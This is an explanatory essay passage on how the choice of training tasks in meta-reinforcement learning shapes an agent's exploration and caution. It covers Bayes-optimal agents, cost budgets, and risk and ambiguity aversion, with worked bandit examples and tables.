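# How training tasks shape exploration and caution in reinforcement learning agents

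## What exploration is and when it is unsafe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers have used it to build Go players and robot controllers, and they now use it to train language models. The agent has to try actions before it knows how they turn out, and some of those trials can do damage. An agent that trains on many tasks also learns either to try unknown actions readily or to keep to a known safe one. Which habit it learns depends on how varied the tasks are, how noisy their feedback is, how long each lasts and what order they come in. Researchers disagree about whether a good choice of tasks is enough to make an agent explore safely.

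### States, actions and rewards

Most work in the field describes a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state, for instance the position of a robot and of the objects around it. The agent takes an action. The environment then returns a number, the reward, and moves to a new state, whose probability depends only on the present state and the action. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing, and it gives each action a probability in each state. In current systems a neural network plays this part, and training changes the policy by changing the network's weights. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write the aim as a search for the policy π with the highest expected return:

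J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The agent gathers its own data, so it knows only the parts of the environment it has visited. If it visits too few, it may settle on a poor policy, but while it looks around, it forgoes reward. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi et al., 2021) calls this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Exploration means taking an action partly for the information it gives, at the risk of a lower reward now, while exploitation means taking the action that looks best given what the agent already knows. The simplest problem with this trade-off is the multi-armed bandit, in which the agent has a limited number of pulls on a row of slot machines ("arms") with unknown payout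 rates.

The crudest way to explore is to act at random. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the agent usually takes the action it estimates to be best, but with some small probability it takes a random one. More directed methods steer the agent towards states and actions it has seldom tried. Amin and colleagues point out that random exploration is slow and, on a real robot, can repeatedly pick the same unsafe action.

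### Exploration in training and exploration after it

"Exploration" refers to two different activities. The first happens during training, while the agent's weights are still changing. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of test environments, gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random at the start of training because it does not yet know what to do. The flailing stops once training ends and the weights are frozen.

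The other kind of exploration is done by a trained agent in an unfamiliar place. Beck and colleagues imagine a robot chef in a kitchen it has never seen. To find the pots, it has to open cabinets and remember what is in them. Its weights don't change as it searches. It learned how to search during training, and it will use that skill wherever its owner puts it to work. A designer can confine exploration during training to a simulator, but this later exploration happens in somebody's home.

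Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) is the usual way to produce this second kind of agent. It trains an agent with memory across many tasks, so that the agent learns how to adapt within a new one. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) present nearly the same design. Both use a recurrent neural network, whose memory is an internal state carried from each step to the next.

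In RL², the training program draws a task from the task distribution, which is the set of training tasks together with how often each comes up. The agent then plays a fixed number of episodes in that task, called its lifetime. At every step the network receives the current state, its own last action, the reward that followed and a flag that marks the end of an episode. Its memory carries over from one episode to the next. When the lifetime ends, the program wipes the memory and draws another task. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward over the whole lifetime. This slow adjustment is called the outer loop, and the fast adaptation within one task, which uses only the memory, is called the inner loop.

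This recipe doesn't reward exploration directly. However, the outer loop adds up reward over all the episodes of a lifetime, so the agent can make up for a detour in the first episode by earning more in the second. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as an implicit need to explore the task as fast as possible. The designer can strengthen that need without changing the tasks by not counting reward from the first few episodes. Beck and colleagues note that the agent then learns to take more risks in those episodes.

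Duan and colleagues tested the design on small mazes with a hidden target, giving the agent two episodes in each maze. In the best training run, successful paths averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, so the agent was using what it had found. In mazes larger than any it had trained on, the averages were 180.1 and 151.8. The agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again. When the researchers gave it five episodes instead of the two it had trained with, the paths got no shorter after the second.

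Wang and colleagues show more clearly that the learning happens in the network's memory. They trained networks on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, froze the weights, and tested them on new bandits. They measured regret, the gap between the reward obtained and the best obtainable in the same task. The best network had lower regret than two standard hand-designed algorithms, but higher regret than the Gittins index, a method that is Bayes-optimal here (it has the highest expected reward when tasks come from a stated prior distribution). When the researchers removed only the reward input, performance fell to chance. They stress that the procedure a network learns can differ sharply from the algorithm that trained it, and can explore in its own way, fitted to the training tasks.

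RL² does not always learn the best exploration strategy for its training tasks. On bandits with 50 arms and 500 pulls, it collected an average reward of 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. Duan and colleagues then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, and it performed as well as the index itself. The network could therefore represent the better strategy, but the outer loop had failed to find it.

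More recent work often replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, the architecture behind language models, which takes the record of past interaction as input. In this approach, called in-context reinforcement learning, the agent uses that record to adapt to a new task while its weights stay fixed. Some of these agents learn by maximising reward across many tasks, as RL² does, and others by imitating the logged progress of an existing learning algorithm.

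### When exploration does harm

The standard statement of the safety problem comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists safe exploration as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. The paper defines safe exploration as making sure that exploratory actions do not have negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. Its running example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

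This definition weighs harm against benefit, so it does not forbid all harm. It also separates unsafe exploration from the problem of a badly written reward. Even if the designer has specified exactly the right goal, the agent may still do damage because it does not yet know what its actions lead to. In a video game the damage is a few lost points, but a robot helicopter can crash. Cleverer exploration is not necessarily safer, because an agent that follows a consistent plan to investigate something dangerous could do more harm than one that acts at random.

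Engineers often prevent unsafe exploration by hard-coding a safe response. For example, they program a helicopter to climb whenever it gets too near the ground, regardless of its policy. Amodei and colleagues agree that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but they doubt that it extends to an agent running a power grid. They think a more general method should be possible, because a little prior knowledge can be enough to tell which actions are dangerous. A person needs to know very little about tigers, for instance, to see that buying a book about them is safer than buying a tiger.

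The words "negative or irrecoverable" cover two different cases. An agent can learn from a harmful but recoverable mistake and use the lesson for the rest of its lifetime, but after an irrecoverable mistake it may have no later steps in which to use it. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) note in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most theoretical guarantees for exploration assume the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Informally, they write, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually." This assumption is false for helicopters, because a crashed helicopter cannot fly back to its starting point, so the guarantees don't apply to them.

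They address this by defining safety as the ability to return. A policy is safe at a chosen level, say 95%, if an operator who interrupts it could still bring the agent home with at least that probability. They show by example that a list of forbidden states can't achieve the same result, because an action may be harmless once but ruinous when repeated. Checking whether a safe policy exists is computationally intractable in general, so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that it can check, which limits exploration somewhat.

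Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object to using reversibility as the criterion for safety because it rules out good irreversible actions, such as a robot chef cooking an egg, along with bad ones. They prefer to let the designer specify directly what counts as harm.

### Costs, budgets and the times at which they apply

The formalism they recommend is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It adds to the ordinary task a second signal, the cost, which the agent receives alongside the reward and which must stay under a limit. Write R for the total reward in an episode, C for the total cost and d for the cost budget. The problem is then to choose the policy π that will

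maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

There can be several costs, each with its own limit, and *CSPO* (2026), a recent algorithm for such problems, starts from the same formulation.

An alternative to a CMDP is to subtract a penalty for harm from the reward. OpenAI explains the difference with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the fine is fixed in advance and the fares are high enough, reckless driving can be the best policy. In a CMDP, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. The designer still has to write a cost function that captures the harm, and Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that this only moves the difficulty from the reward to the cost function. The limit also applies to the expected cost, so a policy that is harmless in 999 episodes and catastrophic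 in one may satisfy it, even if the catastrophe is irrecoverable. Some variants limit the probability of a large cost, or the average over the worst outcomes.

A budget can apply to the trained agent's final behaviour or throughout training, when the agent knows least. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) presented an algorithm meant to guarantee the limit throughout training, even for neural networks, but in tests by Ray and colleagues it did worse than simpler methods that adjust a penalty as they go. Ray and colleagues want researchers to report the average cost over all of training alongside the cost of the finished policy. An agent that crashed ten thousand times in training may drive well by the end, and whether those crashes matter depends on whether they happened in simulation or in the real world.

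The remaining time is in deployment, when a trained meta-RL agent adapts to a new task. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that a safe final policy is not enough, because the agent is still exploring when its actions have real consequences. Their version of the CMDP maximises total return over all the episodes in a new task and requires the expected cost of each episode, including the first, to stay within the budget. The agent's weights no longer change, so any caution in that first episode must come from training or from a safeguard outside the network. In one design tested in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent receives its remaining budget as an input at every step, but how it responds to that input is still learned in training.

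### A choice between the known and the unknown

For example, suppose an agent can choose between a known option with a reward of 0 and an unknown option. With probability 1/4, the unknown option is good and gives a reward of 1 each time. With probability 3/4, it is harmful and gives a reward of −2. Trying it once reveals which it is.

Suppose first that the harm is recoverable, so that after a bad try the agent goes back to the known option. Over a lifetime of n steps, trying the unknown option at the start is worth n/4 − 3/2 on average. With one step, that is −1.25, and the agent should leave the option alone. With ten steps, it is +1, and the agent should try it. The break-even point is six steps. Now suppose that a bad try traps the agent, which then loses 2 at every remaining step. The average becomes −1.25n, so a longer lifetime makes trying the option worse. The agent may have no way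 to tell beforehand which case it is in.

A cost budget changes the answer in another way. Suppose each harmful try has a cost of 1 and the budget is an expected cost of 0.5 per episode. Trying the option once in every episode has an expected cost of 0.75, which exceeds the budget. A policy that tries it in only two out of three episodes meets the budget exactly, but still does harm in half of all episodes.

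There are three main views on how to get an agent to choose well here. The first is that designers should choose training tasks carefully, because an agent that has met enough unfamiliar options in training, both good and harmful, will learn when to try a new one. The second is that designers must build in caution deliberately, through a cost budget or an aversion to risky or unfamiliar options, because reward on ordinary tasks may never teach it. The third is that the agent should be able to defer to a mentor, which is a person or trusted policy that can choose for it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes an agent that leaves its exploring to a mentor and provably comes to perform about as well as the mentor or better.

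## The view that the training tasks decide how much an agent explores

In the choice between a known and an unknown option described above, the unknown option was good with probability 1/4. An agent cannot observe that number at the start of a new task, but its training can supply it. If a designer makes the unknown option good in one training task out of four, an outer loop that fully maximises average reward will produce an agent that tries it whenever lifetimes exceed the break-even point of six steps. If the option is good in only one task out of ten, the break-even lifetime rises to 18 steps, and if it is good in half of the tasks, it falls to two. The designer changes only the mix of tasks across these three cases, keeping the rewards the same and adding no rule about caution.

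The first view, generalised from cases like this, is that a designer who wants a careful agent should choose training tasks that make it careful. The argument is mathematical, and researchers have checked it in tasks small enough to solve exactly.

### The Bayes-optimal argument

The general form of the argument comes from Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. It begins with the quantity that meta-training maximises. Mutti and Tamar (2024), in *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, write the target of training as the policy π with the highest value of

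Σᵢ P(Mᵢ) · Vᵢ(π)

Here P(Mᵢ) is the probability of drawing task Mᵢ, and Vᵢ(π) is the expected return of policy π in that task. The policy may use everything that has happened so far in the task. By definition, a policy that reaches the maximum is Bayes-optimal for the distribution P. The training program usually can't compute this sum, but RL² in effect estimates it from the tasks it draws, so its outer loop moves the policy towards the Bayes-optimal one, whether or not the designer intended this.

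It is less obvious why maximising an average over tasks should produce an agent that learns within a task. The reason is that nobody tells the agent which task it is in. If two tasks have produced the same history so far, the agent has to treat them alike. Now take all the training lifetimes in which the agent has seen some particular history h. The tasks behind those lifetimes occur in the proportions that Bayes' rule gives:

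P(task | h) ∝ P(task) · P(h | task)

The first factor on the right is the prior, or how often the task comes up in training. The second is the probability that the task produces the observations in h, given the actions the agent took. Their product, rescaled to sum to one across tasks, is the posterior, or the probability of each task given h. To earn the highest average reward after h, the agent must therefore choose the action that is best under the posterior, taking into account what the action will reveal for later steps.

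Ortega and colleagues give the example of a predictor trained on coins with unknown biases, where every bias is equally likely. After t tosses with k heads, the ideal predicted probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(t + 2), or two thirds after three heads in four tosses. A network can approximate this prediction without containing the formula. Among the training coins that came up heads three times in four, the next toss is heads two thirds of the time, so a network that predicts well on those coins will output something close to two thirds. Ortega and colleagues describe the training samples as implicitly filtered by Bayes' rule.

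The designer therefore never has to write the prior down. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, give the example of a biologist who wants to predict the length of the next insect of a new species from the few already caught. An ordinary Bayesian model requires an explicit assumption about how lengths vary between and within species. The biologist could instead train a network on a large database of measured insects and get roughly the same predictions without stating that assumption. This is convenient for exploration but also a little worrying, because a designer who puts together a set of training tasks also chooses a prior over how dangerous unfamiliar things are, perhaps without noticing.

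According to Binz and colleagues, the argument requires a network expressive enough to represent the optimal policy and an optimisation procedure that finds it. They consider the first condition fairly unproblematic, because wide enough networks can approximate any continuous function, but they know of no theorem that guarantees the second. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) restates the result for prediction under the same conditions and adds that it extends to other training objectives. When both conditions hold, the network's outputs are nearly indistinguishable from those of an explicit Bayesian predictor, even though its weights no longer change. Ortega and colleagues add that the guarantee doesn't cover inputs that never occurred in training, including histories longer than the training lifetime. What the network does with those inputs depends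 on how well it happens to generalise.

The argument also concerns average performance across tasks. A task that comes up once in a thousand draws has a weight of one thousandth in that average, so an agent can do badly in it with little effect on its score. Mutti and Tamar show that the Bayes-optimal policy differs in general from one that aims for low regret even in the worst task. With M possible tasks, the Bayes-optimal policy's regret in any one of them can be on the order of M times that of another algorithm. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that Bayes-optimal agents are also neutral to risk and to ambiguity, which is the starting point for the second view. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) accepts the Bayesian account of meta-RL as exact in theory, but adds safety as a separate constraint that must hold with high probability.

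### Exploring on the basis of a belief

A Bayes-optimal agent chooses actions based on the state of the environment and its current belief about which task it is in. In *VariBAD*, Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) call this pair a hyper-state. Because the belief is part of the state, the agent can value exploration in the same way as any other behaviour. An action that reveals something moves the agent to a hyper-state with a sharper belief, and the agent values that move by the extra reward it can expect afterwards. They write that the agent seeks information "only insofar as doing so helps maximise expected return". The same uncertainty can therefore justify a search at the start of a lifetime but be worth ignoring near its end, when little time remains to use the information.

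Their example is a five-by-five grid with a goal in an unknown cell. The agent loses 0.1 for every step on an ordinary cell and gains 1 at the goal. After 15 steps the program returns the agent to its starting corner, but the goal stays where it was. The agent's belief is a list of the cells that could still hold the goal, all equally likely, and visiting an empty cell removes that cell from the list. An agent in the middle of the grid should go left or right depending on which cells are still on the list, so its position alone doesn't determine the best action.

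The Bayes-optimal agent searches the remaining cells in a sensible order. An agent using posterior sampling, a common shortcut, picks one possible goal at random, walks straight to it and, if nothing is there, picks another. This is much easier to compute, but the agent repeatedly crosses the same cells. In the comparison by Zintgraf and colleagues, the Bayes-optimal agent performed as well as an agent that knew the goal from the start from the second episode on, while posterior sampling took six episodes to reach that level.

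Computing the Bayes-optimal policy is intractable for all but the smallest tasks, so VariBAD learns an approximation. An encoder network reads the history of the current task and outputs a probability distribution over a short vector representing the task. A decoder network uses that vector to predict all the states and rewards of the agent's lifetime, including future ones. This forces the encoder to capture whatever distinguishes one task from another. The policy receives the current state and the encoder's distribution, so its actions can depend on how uncertain the agent is about the task. After training, the agent no longer uses the decoder, and all weights stay fixed.

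On the grid, the trained agent searched the cells it had not yet visited and matched the informed agent from the third episode. The decoder predicts a reward for every cell, so the researchers could also see the agent's belief. The predicted chance of a reward dropped to zero at each cell the agent had ruled out. On simulated running robots, whose required direction or speed differed from task to task, only VariBAD and plain RL² adapted within a single episode, while the other three methods needed several. RL² is VariBAD without the decoder and the explicit belief, so adapting this quickly doesn't strictly require an explicit belief, although RL² learned more slowly and less stably.

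Zintgraf and colleagues say that outside the training distribution, the encoder's inference will be wrong and the policy will not be able to interpret the resulting belief. An agent in an unfamiliar kind of task would not necessarily register more uncertainty, so it might not become more careful.

### How close trained networks come to the optimum

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the argument directly. They chose 14 tasks whose Bayes-optimal solution they could calculate: ten prediction tasks, such as guessing the next toss of a coin with an unknown bias, and four two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps and began with new task parameters drawn from the prior. They trained ten recurrent networks on each task and compared them with the Bayes-optimal solution.

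For prediction tasks, the researchers measured how far the network's probabilities were from the optimal ones, given identical observations. This doesn't work for bandits, because two optimal policies may choose different arms when both are equally good, so for bandits they compared the rewards collected. By these measures, the trained networks were virtually indistinguishable from Bayes-optimal agents. During training, separate runs began differently and improved on different parts of the episode at different times, but they ended up behaving in nearly the same way.

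A network could behave optimally even if its internal computation is quite unlike Bayesian inference. To test for this, Mikulik and colleagues used a method from theoretical computer science for checking whether one machine can simulate another. A Bayes-optimal coin predictor only has to remember how many heads and tails it has seen. If the network's memory can be translated into those two counts, and the counts then give the right predictions, the optimal predictor simulates the network. The researchers trained a second, small network to translate in both directions.

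Translation from the trained network to the optimal agent worked very well on all the tasks, but translation in the reverse direction was less accurate. The researchers suspect that the network stores more information than it needs. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave the network in two different internal states, and nothing in training penalises that.

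In a control test on the bandits, even untrained networks often had internal states that translated well into those of the optimal agent. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to give each history its own internal state, so the information is there before training. Similar internal states are therefore weak evidence of Bayesian inference. The case for it depends mainly on the outputs, where trained networks clearly differed from untrained ones.

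The tasks also had to be easy, because the researchers needed to know the right answer. A two-armed bandit with 20 pulls involves only a small version of the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. When Duan and colleagues used the same kind of training on bandits with 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network did worse than a strategy it could have represented. Mikulik and colleagues acknowledge that in more complex cases the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, or training may not converge to it, and later experiments have produced both kinds of failure. Their study therefore supports the conditional claim that the tasks determine the exploration when training converges.

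### When the best policy is not to explore

For some task distributions, the Bayes-optimal policy does not explore at all. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) worked out when this happens. They were partly interested in which behaviours an animal is better off being born with and which it is better off learning. They proposed that meta-training similarly determines which behaviours are fixed in an artificial agent and which it learns, depending on how diverse its tasks are, how hard each is to learn and how much time the agent has in each.

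The main example is a bandit with two arms. The first always pays 0. The second has an average payout μ, drawn anew for each lifetime from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ_p. Individual payouts vary around μ with standard deviation σ_l, and the agent has T pulls per lifetime. So σ_p measures how much tasks differ, and σ_l measures how noisy the feedback is. The second arm is worse than the first on average, but better in some lifetimes.

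Suppose the agent pulls the unknown arm n times and then commits to whichever arm looks best. The exploratory pulls earn −1 each on average, so they cost n. Afterwards the agent has an estimate of μ, the posterior mean, which combines the prior mean of −1 with the average observed payout r̄:

μ̂ = (−1/σ_p² + n·r̄/σ_l²) / (1/σ_p² + n/σ_l²)

This is the usual formula for a normal prior with known noise, and *Prior-Dependent Allocations for Bayesian Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification in Structured Bandits* (2024) also uses it. If μ̂ is above 0, the agent keeps the unknown arm and expects μ̂ from each remaining pull. Otherwise it switches to the known arm and gets 0.

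Before it starts, the agent can't know what its estimate will be, but it can work out how far the estimate is likely to move. Across many lifetimes, μ̂ follows a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance

s² = σ_p⁴ / (σ_p² + σ_l²/n)

With more pulls, s grows towards σ_p. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (2015) makes the same observation, that more samples can carry the posterior mean further from where it began. With very noisy feedback s stays small, and the estimate will almost never climb from −1 to above 0. The average of μ̂ over the cases where it is positive, counting the rest as 0, has a standard closed form, and the value of n exploratory pulls is

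V(n) = −n + (T − n) · [ s·φ(1/s) − Φ(−1/s) ]

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. Never exploring has a value of 0. Lange and Sprekeler evaluate the second term numerically and write the spread of μ̂ differently in their appendix, so their exact pull counts need not match those that follow. The figures below are arithmetic from the closed form, not results from their paper.

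With σ_p = σ_l = 1 and T = 100, two exploratory pulls make s² = 2/3 and the bracketed term 0.0435, so V(2) = −2 + 98 × 0.0435, or about 2.3. One pull gives 1.5 and three give 2.2, so two is best. With the same arms and T = 10, one pull gives −0.8 and more pulls do worse, so the agent should never pull the unknown arm. Exploration becomes worthwhile at T = 41. The table shows the effect of changing the tasks.

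| σ_p | σ_l | Lifetimes in which the unknown arm is better | Shortest lifetime at which exploring pays | Best number of exploratory pulls at T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 41 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 31% | 5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2% | about 7,800 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 16% | about 1,020 | 0 |

Halving the task diversity σ_p from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the break-even lifetime by nearly 200. With σ_p = 0.5 and T = 100, exploring wouldn't raise the expected total reward even if a single pull revealed μ exactly, because the unknown arm is too rarely good. When the noise σ_l rises to 5, the unknown arm is good as often as before, but the agent needs 25 times as many pulls to learn the same amount, and each pull loses 1 in reward on average.

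These lifetimes are slightly too long because the agent in the formula must fix the number of exploratory pulls in advance. An agent that could stop after a bad first payout, or pull again after an ambiguous one, would gain more from the first pull and could start exploring at a somewhat shorter lifetime. This simplification doesn't change the direction of the effects. The effect of diversity also isn't limited to normal distributions. *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (2011) shows for a broad family of bandits that the less certain the agent is about the unknown arm, the higher the known arm's payout must be before the agent should stick to it.

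The agents in the last two rows of the table both look cautious, but for different reasons. With σ_p = 0.5, the agent avoids the unknown arm because that arm is nearly always worse. With σ_l = 5, the arm would have been better in about one lifetime in six, and the agent avoids it only because it can't find out in time. Lange and Sprekeler stress that the behaviours worth fixing in advance include those that would take too long to learn, as well as those that always work. This matters to anyone who wants careful agents, because noisy or short training tasks can produce an agent that avoids unfamiliar options whether or not they are dangerous.

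### What the trained networks did

Lange and Sprekeler then trained recurrent networks on the bandit with the RL² method, using a grid of values for σ_p and σ_l and several lifetimes. The networks also received an input showing how much of the lifetime had passed. The researchers measured exploration by testing the networks on bandits in which the known arm was always better and counting pulls of the other arm.

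The networks fell into the two regimes that the theory predicts. In one, they sampled the unknown arm and then settled on whichever arm was better. In the other, they chose the known arm from the start. The boundary between the regimes also shifted with lifetime as predicted, so networks with longer lifetimes explored under conditions where those with shorter lifetimes did not.

The networks also differed internally. In a network that had learned to explore, the internal state moved towards one of two resting points, depending on which arm turned out to be better. A non-exploring network had only one resting point and chose the known arm even when tested on a bandit where the unknown arm was better. It never pulled the unknown arm, so it never got evidence that could change its behaviour.

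Near the boundary, the training tasks alone no longer determine how much an agent explores. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks with different random starting weights on one set of tasks close to the boundary, on the side where exploring is optimal. One group of networks never tried the unknown arm, while the others explored by widely varying amounts. When the tasks were further from the boundary, on either side, all 1,000 networks behaved much alike.

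The formula for V(n) suggests why. With σ_p = 1, σ_l = 5 and a lifetime of 1,100 pulls, just above the break-even point in the table, 28 exploratory pulls are worth about 2.1, but five are worth about −4. A network that explores very little therefore scores better by exploring less, even though exploring much more would be better still. Training improves a network by small steps, so how much it explores at the start can determine whether it ends up exploring at all. Lange and Sprekeler also find two peaks in the expected return near the boundary, one at no exploration and another at a higher level of exploration. They warn against averaging over many trained networks, since the average may not describe any of them.

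This qualifies the first view considerably. Two designers could use the same tasks and the same training algorithm and get one agent that explores and another that doesn't. A designer can reduce this risk by choosing tasks well away from the boundary. Designers can calculate where the boundary is for the bandit, but for a realistic set of tasks they can only find it by training several agents and checking whether they explore.

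### Three goals in a maze

Lange and Sprekeler built a six-by-six grid with three invisible goals to test whether lifetime matters in the same way when the agent has to move around. A small reward is always in the same place, a medium reward is in one of five possible cells, and a large reward is in one of eleven cells along the far edges. Whenever the agent reaches a goal, it collects the reward and goes back to the starting corner. Once it finds a good goal, it can keep returning there until time runs out.

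The researchers trained agents with different lifetimes and found three strategies. Agents with very short lifetimes walked repeatedly to the small reward and never looked for anything else. Those with somewhat longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those with long lifetimes explored the distant cells until they found the large reward, then took a shorter path to it on later trips. The agents that had learned to adapt also kept track of time, and switched to the small reward nearby when too few steps remained to reach the one they had been using.

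Only the number of steps differed between these agents. The maze, the rewards and the training algorithm were the same, and no agent was told to be bold or careful. Here, an agent that keeps to the small reward is keeping to a known safe option. The example illustrates the first view well, though the unexplored part of the maze contained nothing harmful, and an agent whose search failed lost only time.

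The agents' strategies did not adjust well to unfamiliar lifetimes. When Lange and Sprekeler gave each agent more or less time than it had trained with, its return per step fell, and the drop grew with the mismatch. When all the agents had 100 steps, those trained on short lifetimes did progressively worse than the others. The clock in the network's input evidently didn't prevent this, although it had been enough to produce sensible behaviour at the end of a familiar lifetime.

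Most training setups do little to prevent this. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* notes that researchers generally assume the same time horizon for every task in a distribution. An agent trained this way experiences only one lifetime length, so training gives it no incentive to learn how exploration should vary with the time available. Later studies have tested transfer to new lifetimes more widely, with other kinds of agent.

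### The robot that should not break

Lange and Sprekeler discuss robot controllers, which engineers often train in simulation but want to adapt quickly on the real machine, partly because a robot that adapts slowly may damage itself. Training with short lifetimes is the natural way to get quick adaptation, but it favours agents that don't learn, or that use a rule of thumb and explore too little to find the best policy. They conclude that whoever selects the training tasks may have to weigh final performance against speed of adaptation, and that the trade-off may be abrupt instead of gradual.

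An agent that never experiments is safe, as the engineer wanted, if the rule of thumb is harmless wherever the robot works. But if the real machine differs from the simulation in a way that makes the rule harmful, the agent will keep applying it, because it has learned not to learn from new experience.

The bandit also illustrates a further problem with relying on tasks alone. Suppose that pulling the unknown arm sometimes destroyed the agent. The agent would earn nothing from its remaining pulls, but the known arm gives a reward of 0 anyway, so its score would be the same as if it had returned to the known arm. An outer loop that optimizes only this score would not train the agent to avoid the accident. The designer can fix this by giving the accident a large negative reward, which the Bayes-optimal policy will weigh by how often the accident happens in training. But this works only if the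 designer has thought of the accident, included it in the tasks and penalized it appropriately. The first view is therefore most plausible where simulations can represent the relevant dangers, as they can for many collisions and falls, and less plausible where nobody has anticipated the danger.

Lange and Sprekeler mention safe exploration once, along with curriculum design and human-in-the-loop applications, as areas where it matters that a strategy learned for one lifetime may not suit another. They don't claim to have solved safe exploration, and they don't explain the connection, but it is easy to see when a human is in the loop. A person who can stop or reset an agent changes how much time it has, and an agent trained on uninterrupted lifetimes of 100 steps may spend its first 20 on exploration that is useful only if nobody intervenes.

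## The view that caution must be trained or built in on purpose

Supporters of the second view doubt that designers can foresee every danger and put it into the training tasks. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that drives on a snow-covered road for the first time. The snow makes the tyres more likely to slip and makes the road look unlike anything in the car's training data. Most people would slow down, but ordinary training gives the car no particular reason to do so.

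There are two arguments for adding caution on purpose. First, a Bayes-optimal agent maximizes only average reward, so it will accept a small chance of disaster if that raises the average even slightly. Second, it acts as if its training distribution described the world correctly, so it has no separate response to situations outside that distribution.

### Risk and ambiguity

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from ambiguity in 1921. A gambler at a roulette wheel faces risk, because she can't predict where the ball will land but can work out the probabilities. Someone betting on which party will hold the US presidency in six years faces ambiguity, because nobody can work out the probabilities in the same way. A risk-averse agent gives up some expected reward to avoid variable or very bad outcomes whose probabilities it knows. An ambiguity-averse agent prefers options with known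 probabilities to options with unknown ones.

In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind illustrate the difference with two transparent boxes of ten marbles each. The player chooses a box and receives the payoff of one marble drawn at random from it. A green marble pays 1, a white one 0 and a red one −1. The player doesn't know what a blue marble pays. The table shows what three kinds of agent would choose. The Bayes-optimal and risk-averse agents assume that each blue marble is equally likely to pay −1, 0 or 1.

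| Left box | Right box | Bayes-optimal | Risk-averse | Ambiguity-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 red, 3 green | 3 red, 7 green | right | right | right |
| 10 white | 5 red, 5 green | indifferent | left | indifferent |
| 10 white | 10 blue | indifferent | left | left |

The risk-averse agent values a choice a by its average payoff and its variance:

Q(a) = mean(a) + β · variance(a)

A negative β makes the agent risk-averse, a positive one makes it risk-seeking, and β = 0 gives the Bayes-optimal agent. With β = −1, the box of five red and five green marbles is worth 0 − 1 = −1, so the agent takes the white marbles. The ambiguity-averse agent doesn't mind this box, because its contents are known. It holds a set Δ of possible priors instead of a single one, and values each choice under the least favourable:

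Q(a) = min over p in Δ of E_p[ reward | a ]

If one of its priors has every blue marble paying −1, the blue box is worth −1 and the agent avoids it.

Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiments of 1961 suggest that a single pessimistic prior would not have the same effect, at least for people. Suppose someone avoids an urn with an unknown mix of red and green marbles because she expects it to be mostly red, and red loses. If the experimenter swaps the payoffs so that red wins, she should prefer that urn. In Ellsberg's experiments, people choose the urn with the known mix both times, which no single prior can explain.

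Economists disagree about whether this aversion is rational. Some consider it a failing, since a rational agent should be able to settle on a prior. Others reply that it isn't sensible to act confidently on a made-up prior. For a designer, the more practical question is how much useful exploration the aversion prevents.

The earlier choice between a known and an unknown option is a rough illustration. The break-even lifetime was six steps when the unknown option was good with probability 1/4. If an ambiguity-averse agent thinks the probability could be anywhere from 1/20 to 1/4, it plans for 1/20, and the break-even lifetime rises to 38 steps. If its range extends down to zero, it will never try the option, however long it has. Evidence would bring its priors together, and planning for the lowest probability would then make no difference, but the agent can't get that evidence without trying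 the option.

### Rigging the training environment against the agent

The DeepMind researchers wanted to produce these attitudes through meta-training, without writing either formula into the agent. In their method for risk, the agent still learns to maximise average reward, but the training program changes what happens to the agent.

After each action, the program draws ten possible next states from the environment's true dynamics. It looks up the value that the agent's own network currently gives to each state, and then chooses one at random with weights that depend on those values. With enough draws, an outcome o occurs with probability

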